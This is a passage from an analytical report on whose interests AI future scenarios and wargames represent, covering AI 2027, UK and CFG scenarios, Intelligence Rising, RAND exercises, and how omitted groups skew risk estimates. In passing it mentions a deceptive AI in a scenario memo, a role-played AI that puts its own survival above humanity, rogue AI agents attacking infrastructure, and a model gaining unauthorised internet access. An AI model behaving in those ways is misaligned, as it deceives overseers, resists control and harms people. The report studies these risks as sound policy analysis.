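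This counts against CFG's decision to drop job loss from its parameters on the grounds that it depends largely on how autonomous AI systems are. In the British scenarios, job loss also depends on whether employers keep humans involved in most tasks. The "Augmented Growth" narrative attributes their involvement to societal, practical and legal considerations and a shortage of computing power, but doesn't identify who is behind those considerations. Patients, professional bodies, insurers or judges could be the ones insisting that a human sign off the diagnosis or the court report. An official who wants "Augmented Growth" instead of "Transformation Economy" needs to know which of these groups to back.

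Displaced workers affect events only by spending less. In "Transformation Economy", only half of the workers AI replaces find new jobs, and unemployment and falling wages cut consumer spending enough to cancel almost all the growth that AI should have brought. In "Take-Off", unemployment is even higher, but luxury spending and an investment boom keep the economy growing. A group can therefore change a scenario's outcome as a variable in an economic model, even if the scenario omits its viewpoint and none of its members helped write it.

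The same people achieve less as citizens. "Transformation Economy" has large anti-AI protests, populist parties that campaign against AI, and AI as the decisive political issue. None of this leads to anything in Britain, because the scenarios leave out any action by the UK government. That omission is sensible, since officials will use the scenarios to test what the government should do. But British voters influence AI mainly by changing what their government does, so the scenarios exclude most of their power. The Government Office for Science partly acknowledges the problem. It notes that public trust could turn out to be one of the most important influences on adoption, particularly if distrust led to heavy government intervention, but then says that such intervention is out of scope.

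People keep some private influence. In "Slow Burn", public opposition deters some organisations from using AI at all and discourages certain uses in hospitals, schools and the justice system. But a minister who tests a five-year plan against these futures won't learn that angry voters might remove them from office before the plan ends.

Writing from London adds concerns missing from the American story. Profits from AI flow abroad, income tax receipts fall just as the welfare bill rises, and access to the best models can depend on a country's geopolitical alignment. Britain knows little about what is happening for much of *AI 2027*, but here its budget and trade deficit are part of the story. The change of author adds much less about countries poorer than Britain. "Open Frontier" presents most of the world outside the US and Europe as the territory where Chinese AI has become the default.

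Thirteen government bodies took part in the workshops, and the team thanks 16 outside experts by name, from universities, think tanks and companies including Google DeepMind and IBM. No trade union is listed as a contributor, and neither is the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays Britain's unemployment benefits, although unemployment reaches or passes recession levels in two of the five futures.

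"Take-Off" also closely resembles the American scenario, *AI 2027*. In both, people dismiss a leaked memo's warning about a deceptive AI, America's closest intelligence allies get limited access to its models, a small lead could leave an opponent blind and defenceless in cyberspace, and companies pay people to record themselves doing tasks that AI still does poorly. The British team may have borrowed from *AI 2027*, or both teams may have drawn on the same conversations. Either way, their agreement about who matters is weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked independently. CFG's set has a similar overlap with the American team.

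### The three sets side by side

CFG distinguishes its storylines mainly by how fast AI progresses and how concentrated its development is. A reader who wants to know which storyline the world is in would therefore watch the technology and its owners. Europe plays a bigger part than in the American scenario, at least in "Plateau", where it builds on open-source AI while American investment stalls.

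The table shows how people outside governments and AI companies figure in each set, and who has the viewpoint instead.

| Scenario | Who helped write it | What outsiders do | Whose viewpoint | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Five authors, with comments from over 100 people, including dozens of AI experts | Protest, and favour talks with China, without effect | Leaders, AI researchers, AI agents | Approval ratings; the death of nearly everyone |
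| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | The same | Help to swing the 6–4 vote; vote in the 2028 election | Leaders, committee members, AI agents | Payments to displaced workers, basic income and inequality, mostly in words |
| CFG, five storylines | Its own staff and senior fellows, with outside AI experts | Protest, mostly without effect; influence policy in "Diplomacy" | Mainly an outside narrator's, for policymakers | Job losses in several storylines |
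| Government Office for Science, five scenarios | Civil servants and 16 named experts | Hold back adoption in "Slow Burn"; protest elsewhere without any change in UK policy | An official's overview, with no characters | Displacement, scored from 1 to 5 |

Outsiders are counted fairly often, act occasionally, and never have the viewpoint. Viewpoint may be more than a literary matter, because a writer who follows a character from the inside has to work out what that character knows, wants and will try next. The president in *AI 2027* receives a memo with options, picks one, sees it fall short and tries something stronger. The protesters in Washington hold one protest, and the story doesn't describe what they learned from it or whom they contacted afterwards. A good modeller could give them a strategy without giving them a viewpoint, but characters in these scenarios tend to have both or neither.

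### Who gains from a recommended future

*AI 2040*, by the same American team, should be judged more strictly because its authors recommend it. Rodriguez and Cox, who summarise an interview about the plan, report that the authors give something like it a 5–20% chance of happening. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the authors, puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if it does happen. Everyone on Earth would bear that risk, but the US and Chinese governments would take the decisive steps. The authors argue that every alternative is worse.

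Hardly anyone in the plan lives on wages by the late 2030s. People live instead on a citizens' dividend, which Rodriguez and Cox say more than covers their material needs. According to a footnote that a reader quotes below the AI Futures Project's announcement, world output grows roughly 200-fold during the 2030s and, because of the dividend, so does the real wealth of "the average human". An arithmetic average would rise with output even if one person owned everything, so the mention of the dividend suggests that the authors mean a typical person. In that case, the claim depends on governments continuing to pay billions of people whose work they no longer need.

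The dividend is smaller for people outside America. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Job less utopia macroeconomics in the age of AGI* explains that the authors' only reason for this is plausibility. That would be a good reason in a forecast, but it is awkward in a recommendation, because a reader in Jakarta is being asked to support a plan that gives her less on the ground that Americans wouldn't agree to anything else. The authors could reply that a plan with equal shares would be easy to write but also easy to ignore, and that they want something plausible enough to aim for. Perhaps it would be best to print both the shares they expect and the shares they would choose, so readers can see the difference.

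The reader who quotes the footnote admires the plan's detail but thinks it neglects politics. In the story, presidential candidates try out increasingly dramatic ideas about AI as voters press them. The reader asks why none of them simply promises to take over the AI companies, since that would be popular and go further than any rival's proposal. The team had already considered state control in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, where the president brings the leading companies under partial government control after bargaining with their chief executives. If voters instead forced a takeover during a campaign, it could come earlier, on cruder terms, and without the executives' cooperation. The reader may be wrong about how American politics would go, but the objection shows that asking what voters would do next can add a new branch to a scenario.

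### Scenarios that start somewhere else

Harrington and Dillahunt, whom Barnett and colleagues quote, complain that popular scenarios of future technology centre on the needs of white, affluent citizens of rich countries. They offer this as an observation and give no count. It hardly fits the big AI scenarios, which centre on officials and executives. In those scenarios affluent citizens, like other citizens, appear mostly as percentages.

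Some of the studies in the review take other viewpoints. One team worked with the ovaHimba, an Indigenous people of north-western Namibia and south-western Angola. Residents walked through their communities together and discussed what technology might help them, with green energy as the theme. Another team worked with Imazighen in a remote part of Morocco on ways to reduce the effects of illiteracy, and used storyboards without text so that people who couldn't read could take part. In Detroit, working-class residents imagined their own technological futures in a project where they had at least as much say as the researchers.

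These scenarios start from a need in a particular place and describe what technology could do about it, while the public AI scenarios start from what the most advanced AI can do and describe what happens to the world. Starting from a local need raises questions that a forecast of AI capabilities is unlikely to reach, such as whether a person who can't read could use the technology at all. But the Namibian and Moroccan studies aren't about advanced AI, and nobody could use them to estimate the risk of an arms race. They show that people far from the technology can build scenarios of the future with some help from researchers, but not what those people would do in a world like the one in *AI 2027*, because nobody asked them about it.

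The Government Office for Science suggests that officials using its AI scenarios discuss how someone in another part of the world would read them, and whether that person would prefer a different future. As written, the exercise is for British civil servants, who would have to guess the answers. A department could instead ask people in Nairobi or Manila by video call, at little cost.

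## Who gets a seat in AI wargames?

In a written scenario, the author decides what everybody does. In a tabletop exercise, each player decides for one role, and the facilitator decides the rest. If a group has a seat, somebody spends several hours thinking about its next move, whereas a group without one depends mostly on the facilitator, who also has to run the exercise.

### One seat for the press and the public

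The AI Futures Project has turned *AI 2027* into a tabletop exercise. *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, a notice from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, describes one session. The scenario starts in January 2028, when a leading American company has just built an AI that can work like a remote employee. Each turn takes about 30 minutes and covers one to three months of simulated time. A session lasts three to four hours, which allows at most eight turns, or two simulated years.

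The players represent the US government, the AI company, China, the press and public, and the AIs themselves. Each player does what their actor would realistically do, given its knowledge and incentives. The facilitator, called "Reality", plays the rest of the world and settles contested actions, rolling dice when the outcome is uncertain. The dice rolls cover only outcomes that someone in the room has thought of.

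Suppose the company's player moves half of its chips from paying customers to research, and hospitals lose the system that schedules their operations. The player acting as Reality has to remember that hospitals were customers, work out how they would respond and decide whether a minister would hear about it, while also settling a cyberattack and a dispute over export controls. Another player could bring up the hospitals, but probably won't unless it helps their own side. If nobody thinks of the hospitals, their loss doesn't affect the game, and the players may conclude that the move had no downside.

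Ordinary people share a seat in this exercise with the press, which often wants something different. A newspaper, for example, may want to publish a leak that would set off a bank run. The public is also divided, since a laid-off translator and a pensioner with AI shares may vote for opposite policies. One player has to settle these conflicts alone, and the others see only the result, so the public will tend to look more united than it is. By contrast, the AI company's leadership and safety team are separate roles, so they can argue in front of the other players.

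Seats vary between sessions. The AI researcher Steven Adler describes one with a dozen players, where the people playing a US president and his chief of staff sat opposite him and another man played the whole AI safety community. The organisers assigned each player a character "who has influence over AI development and its impacts". They had to judge in advance who had that influence, as in the optional stakeholder step of intuitive logics.

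Adler played the AI and began by rolling dice to determine its values. The AI turned out not to be evil, but it would put its own survival above doing right by humanity. The game uses dice for this because the AI Futures Project thinks nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as intended. Nobody knows how the public would react to mass layoffs either, and players could roll for that just as quickly.

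Tabletop exercises helped shape *AI 2027*, and sessions like Adler's now take their pace of AI progress from it. A group left out of the exercises could easily be left out of the scenario too, and vice versa.

### Eight leaders and a chaos score

Researchers from Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State universities developed Intelligence Rising, another role-play game about the future of AI. They wanted decision-makers to be able to test their assumptions, according to the game's project page at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The game now has five versions for different audiences.

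*Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes more than 30 AI role-play events with 3 to 70 participants each. In the early, free-form games, players chose their own roles, which ranged from health officials and weapons companies to advocacy groups and the UN. A game typically had four to eight turns, each covering one or two years. Unemployment, unrest, religion and new social movements each came up in at least one game.

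The facilitator still had great power over everyone else. In one game, three players took the roles of the presidents of the US, China and the EU, and the facilitator determined technological progress and the effects of their actions. In the final summary, set in 2035, unemployment is 17.1% and people are "content for the most part" because of social services such as a basic income. *AI 2027* similarly describes displaced workers as happy. A player representing the unemployed might have agreed, or might have asked how much the basic income was and who could take it away.

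Avin and colleagues knew that these games depended heavily on the facilitator's understanding of the world. They tried to improve it by keeping up with research on AI and AI strategy, which probably covers computer chips better than life on a basic income. They also held a debrief after each game where players could dispute how the facilitator had resolved their actions, which is useful but can only catch mistakes that somebody in the room can recognise.

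Avin and colleagues also asked players to take some unlikely actions. As a rule of thumb, about one in ten should be something the player thinks has only a 10% chance of happening. This helps a game turn up possibilities that a cautious forecaster would miss. But a group without a player takes no unlikely actions unless the facilitator takes them on its behalf, so the surprises will come mainly from groups that have players.

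The later, more structured version has eight roles:

- the president and the defence minister of China;
- the president and the defence secretary of the US;
- the chief executive and the head of the AI lab at Tencent, the Chinese technology company;
- the chief executive and the head of the AI lab at Alphabet, Google's parent company.

Each organisation has a limited supply of AI talent to assign to projects, and players roll one die for each unit of talent they commit. Most other people are represented only by "world chaos", a single score for global instability. It covers various harmful side effects of AI, including the risk that excitement about AI distracts states from inequality or climate change. Players can raise or lower the score, but the people it represents can't negotiate or pursue their own plans.

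The free-form games differed so much that Avin and colleagues found it hard to identify patterns. This was a good reason to have fewer roles, because a fixed cast makes games easier to compare. In the structured games, players usually needed to cooperate on AI safety to reach a good outcome, and cooperation was easier when it started early or when they recognised a common threat. Players also nearly always put as much as they could into more advanced AI, even after earlier advances had proved risky.

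The facilitators have since drawn similar lessons from a larger set of 43 games over four years. In *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) emphasise that AI races are destabilising, that international cooperation is crucial for avoiding catastrophe, and that corporate and national interests are hard to align.

These lessons come from 43 games, so they are less likely to reflect one odd group of players. But the game is built around states and companies, so the lessons are about them too, and more games with the same roles wouldn't show whether anyone else matters. The roles may also help explain why players keep pushing research forward. All eight are leaders of a government, a defence ministry, a company or an AI lab, and the rules are largely about research. Real leaders might behave the same way, but voters, employees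 and courts would also be trying to stop them.

Avin and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, listing as a shortcoming their focus on powerful actors rather than "actors with marginalized standpoints". They add that other role-plays have taken such standpoints and, when done well, built empathy or systems thinking. They suggest this as a possible direction for their own game.

Their literature review cites a stronger argument for adding seats, which comes from research by Green, Graefe and Armstrong on predicting decisions in conflicts. Experts and novices both predicted very poorly when they only imagined themselves in the other person's position. When people took on the roles and interacted with one another, their decisions matched the real ones much more closely. A facilitator who plays the rest of the world has to imagine the positions of dozens of people at once. The result may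 not fully apply to AI wargames, because the conflicts studied had identifiable protagonists. A million displaced workers don't make decisions together, and one player may be no better than the facilitator at guessing what they would do.

Many players of Intelligence Rising had little idea what the head of an AI lab does, but the organisers kept the role and wrote a character sheet to help. Organisers could do the same for a data worker in Kenya, so a role need not be left out because nobody in the room would know how to play it.

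### Inside RAND's National Security Council

RAND's exercises are much more like a government meeting. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a scenario called "Robot Insurgency", which began in spring 2025. Players take the roles of the National Security Council's principals, the senior officials who advise the US president on security, and the facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. A run takes two hours, and players don't need to prepare.

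In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are now spreading around the world and taking over factories. RAND writes the scenario for both turns in advance, so if the players shut down a city's water system in the first turn, the second will include residents without water only if RAND had already written that in.

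Smith and colleagues give a breakdown of the participants, which adds up to 50 people:

| Participants | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former US government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former US government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
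| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

Two-thirds of the participants were analysts, and the fourth run was the only one in which every player was a current or former official. In the third run, nine of the twelve players were junior analysts. RAND was evidently willing to let people play roles they had never held.

Smith and colleagues first recruited officials whose offices had worked significantly on AI policy. They then added officials from agencies with national security responsibilities that advanced AI might affect, policymakers who had shown an interest in AI, and people recommended by invitees or RAND's own AI policy experts. They chose analysts for their familiarity with AI and its implications for national security. They say they particularly wanted a broad range of participants because the effects of advanced AI are so uncertain and varied. But every recruitment step started from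 AI policy or national security, and people tend to recommend others they know through work.

The group of players may have been narrow even for a discussion among officials. Smith and colleagues list invitations to the Departments of War (formerly Defense), State, the Treasury and Commerce, and to the intelligence community. They don't list the Department of Homeland Security, although the players relied on its list of critical sectors to decide which infrastructure to protect. Still, somebody may have played the homeland security secretary, and some of the former officials may have worked at the department.

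Two of the four groups discussed how the public would respond. In the first turn, they wanted to keep public panic from affecting their preferred response. In the second, they also considered how people might try to defend themselves against the AI. Some players thought civilians could help, perhaps by destroying dangerous machines. Others objected that vigilantes might wreck systems the government needed to end the crisis. They agreed that the government would need effective messages for civilians, but not on what civilians should do.

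This discussion improves on the old cybersecurity script in which the public panics. The players recognised that people might act on their own and that this could help or hurt, but they mostly discussed what the government should tell people to do. Some people would attack a delivery robot with a hammer without waiting for advice, and the plan depends partly on how many. Smith and colleagues conclude that the government needs to track how the public sees the threat and is likely to respond.

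The players also expected their emergency actions to have significant social and economic side effects, and asked for estimates of them that they didn't have. All four groups wanted to shut down machines that the AI might have infected and isolate infrastructure to protect it from attack. An engineer from a water company could probably have told them how long a city can manage on stored water, without representing anyone's interests. Somebody who cares for a relative on a home ventilator might have asked what happens when the power goes off. Officials can think of such questions too, and players in two runs raised concerns about civil rights when they discussed fitting shutdown switches to many products.

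### Officials who disagree

A group of officials and analysts won't necessarily think alike. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), a companion report with the same main title, describes six runs in which China launches a $200 billion programme to build human-level AI within a year. An American company then claims to have built it first and asks for government support. Players who worried most about falling behind China wanted to slow China's progress or speed up America's. Those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China. This is one of the biggest disagreements in AI policy, and it arose without RAND bringing in a wider range of players.

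The same players often recommended investing more capital and relaxing energy regulations to help AI companies. People who live beside a new power station might not change that recommendation, but they could say whether they would go to court over the station, which would affect how soon it could supply electricity.

RAND Europe used a similar format for three exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, described in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played members of a cabinet. In the scenario, criminals were using an AI model for cyberattacks, and the government had publicly backed and funded the model's developer. The officials had to consider the embarrassment and economic cost of turning against a company they had supported. A cabinet game is good at bringing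 out this kind of problem, because an outsider might simply tell the government to act and not see why it hesitates.

One lesson from these exercises was that specific, practical information for the most exposed people and organisations was more useful than broad warnings or silence. The lesson sounds sensible, though it rests on officials' judgment of what would be useful to other people. A small business owner could have read the proposed message and said whether she knew what to do next.

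Some wargames have a narrow range of participants simply because it is much easier to recruit people who are already at the venue. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025), for example, reports on an AI crisis exercise held alongside a symposium in Washington for people from government, industry, universities and think tanks.

### Exercises with a wider cast

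The Brennan Center for Justice, an American law and policy institute, ran five exercises in May and June 2024 about an authoritarian president taking office. The forum post *It is time to start war gaming for AGI* reproduces the Center's description of the 175 participants, who included labour leaders, faith leaders and grassroots activists as well as former governors, cabinet members and generals. Their roles included cabinet secretaries, military officers, judges, local governments, the news media and parts of civil society. Two of the exercises took place on Zoom, according to an organiser writing in The Bulwark, so not all participants had to travel.

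That is an average of 35 people per exercise, compared with 12 or 13 in RAND's four runs. The Brennan Center needed a larger cast because it wanted to know how an authoritarian agenda might fare against lawful efforts to check it. In The New Republic's *I Helped Run "War Games" on Trump's Plans. They Were Not Reassuring*, an organiser says they were looking for strategies that might work against such an agenda. An exercise with only the president's cabinet could not have tested this, because the people doing the checking would have been missing. This supports matching the cast to the question, but it doesn't show that adding people always improves an exercise. The participants were also hardly a cross-section of the public, since even the workers' representatives were leaders.

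In September 2025, the University of British Columbia held two sessions about AI and an election in a fictional country called Cascadia. *Stress-Testing AI Threats to Elections*, by Mathews, Sawyer and colleagues, describes five groups of participants: government, civil society, academia, technology companies and "nefarious influencers". Each group received a list of actors to represent. Civil society included civil liberties advocates, journalists, and groups speaking for religious and ethnic minorities. The roles also included a teenage influencer willing to spread disinformation for profit.

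This avoids making one player represent a united public. The groups first responded to sexualised deepfakes of candidates that few people had seen, and then to a late campaign claiming that ballot-counting machines were faulty. One civil society group struggled to decide whether to demand action against deepfakes that might not break the law. A group of academics debated whether exposing harmful content would spread it further. Participants also considered the risks of letting election officials order content removed, and afterwards said they better appreciated that sectors are not uniform. RAND's players had asked for estimates of their measures' possible effects on society. The Cascadia players had no estimates either, but some of their roles gave them reasons to argue about the side effects.

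The players were academics and practitioners, so the roles were more varied than the people playing them. A professor may be able to play a teenage influencer well enough to show that one could cause trouble, but will be less reliable at predicting what the influencer would post.

The surveys don't show a large effect on opinion. Among the 27 people surveyed, the average rating of AI's threat to elections rose from 3.9 to 4.0 on a five-point scale. (Mathews and colleagues seem to have swapped the overall averages for takedown powers and the role of academics, since each fits only the session averages for the other.) No comparison group played with fewer roles, so it is impossible to tell whether the variety of roles affected these ratings.

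### Should a cabinet game seat only a cabinet?

RAND has good reasons for including only a narrow range of players. A real meeting of the National Security Council's principals doesn't include a nurse or a resident of Los Angeles, and adding them would make the exercise less like the meeting it is meant to prepare people for. RAND also wants to observe the officials' habits. Time is limited too, since 16 players sharing two hours equally would have seven and a half minutes each, even with no time spent explaining the crisis.

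This is a convincing reason to keep other people out of the meeting, but they could still have a part in the exercise. The original wargames had players for both armies. The enemy commander had a player because his moves could ruin the plan, even though he would never attend the other side's staff meeting. The public could ruin a plan too, as RAND's players recognised when they worried about panic and vigilantes. RAND could keep its cabinet as it is and have two people in the next room decide what residents and hospitals do after the first turn. It could then no longer script the whole second turn in advance, and different runs would be harder to compare.

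How much a missing group matters also depends on how much time the game covers. The week between RAND's two turns is long enough for people to empty shops, withdraw their savings or smash robots, but probably too short for a new political movement to win anything. The *AI 2027* exercise can cover two years, which is enough for strikes and a congressional election. A typical game of Intelligence Rising covers at least four years, so it includes an American presidential election. If no one represents the voters in a game with a president, the facilitator has to decide whether the president stays in office.

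The reply doesn't apply to exercises that aren't about a cabinet decision. Players in the *AI 2027* exercise are supposed to build "the most plausible branch of the future". That is a forecast, so the exercise can safely leave out only groups that wouldn't change the forecast.

RAND's conclusions are fairly modest. Smith and colleagues list the information, capabilities and plans that players wanted, and leave judgments about the best policies until they have run more exercises. Even if the list accurately records what officials would want in a crisis, it may be a poor guide to what the country would need. For example, officials asked for a way to shut down connected machines quickly, but hospital managers might have asked for a way to exempt theirs.

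## How could leaving people out make a risk estimate wrong?

A planner can ignore hospital managers, and most of the world besides, and still choose the right strategy. To see when the omission does damage, it helps to write down what a risk estimate contains. People comparing strategies usually want the one with the lowest expected loss. For a strategy s, that is

L(s) = Σₒ P(o | s) × [ℓ₁(o, s) + ℓ₂(o, s) + … + ℓₙ(o, s)]

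In words: for each possible outcome o, add up what groups 1 to n would lose, and multiply the total by the probability of that outcome under the strategy. Then add the results for all the outcomes. A gain counts as a negative loss. (The sum needs a common unit for a company's lost revenue and a family's lost income, and people can reasonably disagree about the exchange rate.)

Leaving a group out of a risk estimate can cause four errors. The analyst may fail to count the group's losses. The probabilities may be wrong, because people who are about to lose something often strike, sue, resign or vote. The analyst may never consider a strategy that only this group would have suggested. And several analysts may all leave out the same group and take their agreement as a sign that they are right. An analyst can avoid one of these errors and still make another, for instance by calculating a group's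 losses accurately but failing to anticipate a strike.

### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A government and an AI company are deciding how quickly an AI system should take over from the people who direct a country's freight trains. If the system fails badly, the whole network stops, and the government and the company lose 100 between them. A fast release has a 10% chance of causing this crisis, so its expected loss is 10. A phased release lowers the chance to 8% but adds a loss of 3 from the delay, for a total expected loss of 11, so the fast release looks slightly better.

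Neither total includes the human dispatchers. The table adds them in three different ways.

| Case | Fast release | Phased release | Lower loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government and company only | 10% × 100 = 10 | 8% × 100 + 3 = 11 | Fast |
| (a) Dispatchers lose 6 or 2 | 10 + 6 = 16 | 11 + 2 = 13 | Phased |
| (b) Dispatchers' losses have no weight, but they react | 14% × 100 = 14 | 9% × 100 + 3 = 12 | Phased |
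| (c) Dispatchers lose 6 either way | 10 + 6 = 16 | 11 + 6 = 17 | Fast |

In case (a), dispatchers lose 6 if the railway dismisses them at once and 2 if they have time to retrain, and counting those losses flips the ranking. In case (b), the analyst ignores the dispatchers' losses but notices that the most experienced ones will resign as soon as they hear about a fast release, leaving nobody who can route trains by hand when the system fails. The ranking flips again, but here the extra losses fall on the company itself and the government. In case (c), the dispatchers suffer just as much under either plan, so the ranking holds.

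The size of a group's loss matters less than how much that loss differs between the options. Fast release was ahead by 1, so adding a group that loses 2 more under fast release would reverse the choice, but adding a group that loses 500 under either plan would not. The same is true of reactions. If resignations added four percentage points to the chance of a crisis under both plans, the totals would be 14 and 15, and fast release would still be the better choice. If fast release had been ahead by 40, hardly any missing group could have changed the answer.

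Case (c) can still lead to a bad choice. Suppose the government could also keep the human dispatchers, at a total cost of 12 to itself and the company. Counting only their own costs, the two would rank this option last, behind the options that cost 10 and 11, and they may drop it. Including the dispatchers' losses raises those two totals to 16 and 17 but leaves this one at 12, which makes keeping the dispatchers the best option. A loss that is the same under every remaining option can't help anyone choose among them, but it can show that a better option was ruled out. AI scenarios that take rapid automation for granted, and compare only ways of managing it, are open to this mistake.

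Adding people can also make a strategy look safer, even if they were added because current estimates seemed too low. For example, the dispatchers might stay and catch the system's errors. If that cut the chance of a crisis to 6% under fast release and 7% under phased release, the expected losses would be 6 under fast release and 10 under phased release, and the original estimate would have overstated the losses from both. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a similar criticism of scenarios in which AI causes harm gradually. The two he examines most closely include feedback that makes the risks worse, but none that reduces them.

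### Lawsuits, ballots and building permits

There is plenty of recent evidence about reactions. On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. According to Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026), the nonprofits want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. They are suing under California's unfair competition law, and say the threat from AI has forced them to divert resources from other planned work.

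State officials have sued too. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June, and in September asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight more states sued OpenAI in October, seeking to stop it from developing self-improving AI unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values.

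The Florida motion was still pending in mid-November, and the nonprofits may well lose. Even a forecaster who gave them a 2% chance of winning would have to multiply that by the enormous consequences of a court-ordered halt. It is harder to tell whether the suits have already had an effect. After Florida's September filing, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. But in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI gives a different reason for a pause from 20 September to 1 October: a research model had gained limited internet access. If that was the same pause, it might have happened without Florida's filing.

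The nonprofits' complaint also quotes warnings by the companies' leaders. This fits another of Jedlička's arguments, that people respond to the AI they expect as well as the AI they have. He compares this to a bank run, in which a false rumour of bankruptcy can bankrupt a sound bank. A scenario in which nobody objects until AI does serious harm may therefore place the public's reaction too late.

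Opposition to data centres has gone beyond the lawsuits. Stanciuc reports in *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (2026) that voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures in the midterm elections of 3 November 2026. In Piqua, an Ohio city of 20,000 where Meta plans a $1 billion site, residents removed the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed it. An exit poll found that 76% of voters would oppose a data centre in their own community.

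These voters were worried about energy bills, land use and local control, according to Betz's *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (2026). Those concerns don't come up much in stories about superintelligence. In Georgia, utility bills became a central issue in special elections in 2025, when Democrats won two seats on the commission that regulates utilities. They took control of it a year later, according to Ruddock's *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (2026). Ruddock also quotes a Texan organiser who says rural people resented closing schools for lack of money while data centres received billions, but she adds that a single issue rarely decides a statewide race. *AI 2027*, by contrast, limits the public reaction in late 2026 to one protest in Washington. It correctly predicted that many people would be angry, but a resident of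 Piqua could have pointed out that zoning decisions also mattered.

### How much has the opposition changed?

Scripps News' *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026) includes towns, cities and counties that have banned data centers outright. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counts at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in the first quarter. The same group counted 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). Both project totals include projects that start as little as two months late as well as those that developers abandon.

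SemiAnalysis checked the bans project by project and found a much smaller effect, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. Of about 21 gigawatts of capacity planned in areas with a ban, only about 2.3 gigawatts, in three projects, was likely to be delayed. Most bans did not apply to a project's site or permit, or did not affect its timeline. The delayed capacity equals about 6% of the 38 gigawatts due to come online in 2027. If capacity were doubling every year, losing 6% would set it back by about a month.

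On those figures, a forecaster who had ignored local opposition until October 2026 would have been nearly right about the supply of computing power. This supports using scenarios that include only a few groups, and it comes from a case where the public was unusually active.

It may not hold for long. The audit predates the November votes and excludes Texas, where Governor Greg Abbott told the state's environmental regulator in September to halt data centre permits. He then lost to a candidate who had campaigned for a moratorium. Stanciuc cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that the states likely to restrict data centres hold about 45% of planned American capacity. According to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*, New York has already paused environmental permits for up to a year for sites that use at least 50 megawatts. Maine's legislature also passed a moratorium,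 but the governor vetoed it because it didn't exempt a project with strong local support. The Maine case suggests that a scenario could go wrong by giving "the neighbours" a single opinion.

Even a large delay caused by local opposition could lower the risk or raise it. Fewer data centres might give safety researchers more time, or companies might build in countries that supervise them less. An analyst who adds local opposition to a scenario has to work out which is more likely.

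### Options nobody proposed

A missing option is hard to find by checking the figures, since they may all be correct. Cairns and colleagues describe a dispute over a proposed coal mine in Malaysia, in which two analysts, Gregory and Keeney, asked stakeholder representatives what they wanted to achieve. The discussions produced new policies that all the parties could accept.

In the railway example, the dispatchers might suggest that the AI system start with the night shifts the railway can't fill. Suppose this lowered the chance of a crisis to 6% and the delay caused a loss of 2. The total loss for the government and the company would then be 8, less than under either original plan, and the dispatchers would lose less too.

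A planner might have thought of the night shifts without asking the dispatchers. Cairns and colleagues also cite negotiations in which analysts worked out the other side's aims without access to it, even where it may have been hiding them. But those analysts had set out to study those aims, and a planner who has never considered the dispatchers has no reason to study theirs. So this error is a strong reason to think carefully about a missing group, but a weaker reason to invite its members, unless they foresee things that outsiders wouldn't.

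### When agreement is weak evidence

Suppose ten reviewers read a scenario and each has a 50% chance of noticing a serious mistake. If their judgments are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is 1 in 1,024. If they all learned the subject from the same papers, and would all notice the mistake or all miss it, the chance is 1 in 2. When all ten miss it, the scenario's writers see ten satisfied reviewers in both cases.

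Real reviewers fall somewhere between these extremes. The overlap between the experts behind *AI 2027* and the Centre for Future Generations' scenarios is one reason to worry, and Jedlička gives another. Several recent papers describe a gradual loss of human control or a steady advance toward superhuman AI. Their mechanisms differ, but he finds that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. In one of them, Ishizaki and Sugiyama state explicitly that their model "operates under the assumption of no external disruptions" apart from limited resources. A reader who treated these papers as independent evidence for the same future would count that assumption several times.

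If ten reviewers with the same training have estimated a risk, adding a union official who knows less about AI could improve the estimate more than adding an eleventh reviewer with that training. This could be true even if she is wrong more often than the reviewers, as long as she is wrong about different things.

### Can a fixed cast show people losing influence?

The examples so far have treated a group's power as fixed, but it may change during a scenario. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could permanently lose control of its future without a sudden jump in AI capabilities or a coordinated power grab by AI systems.

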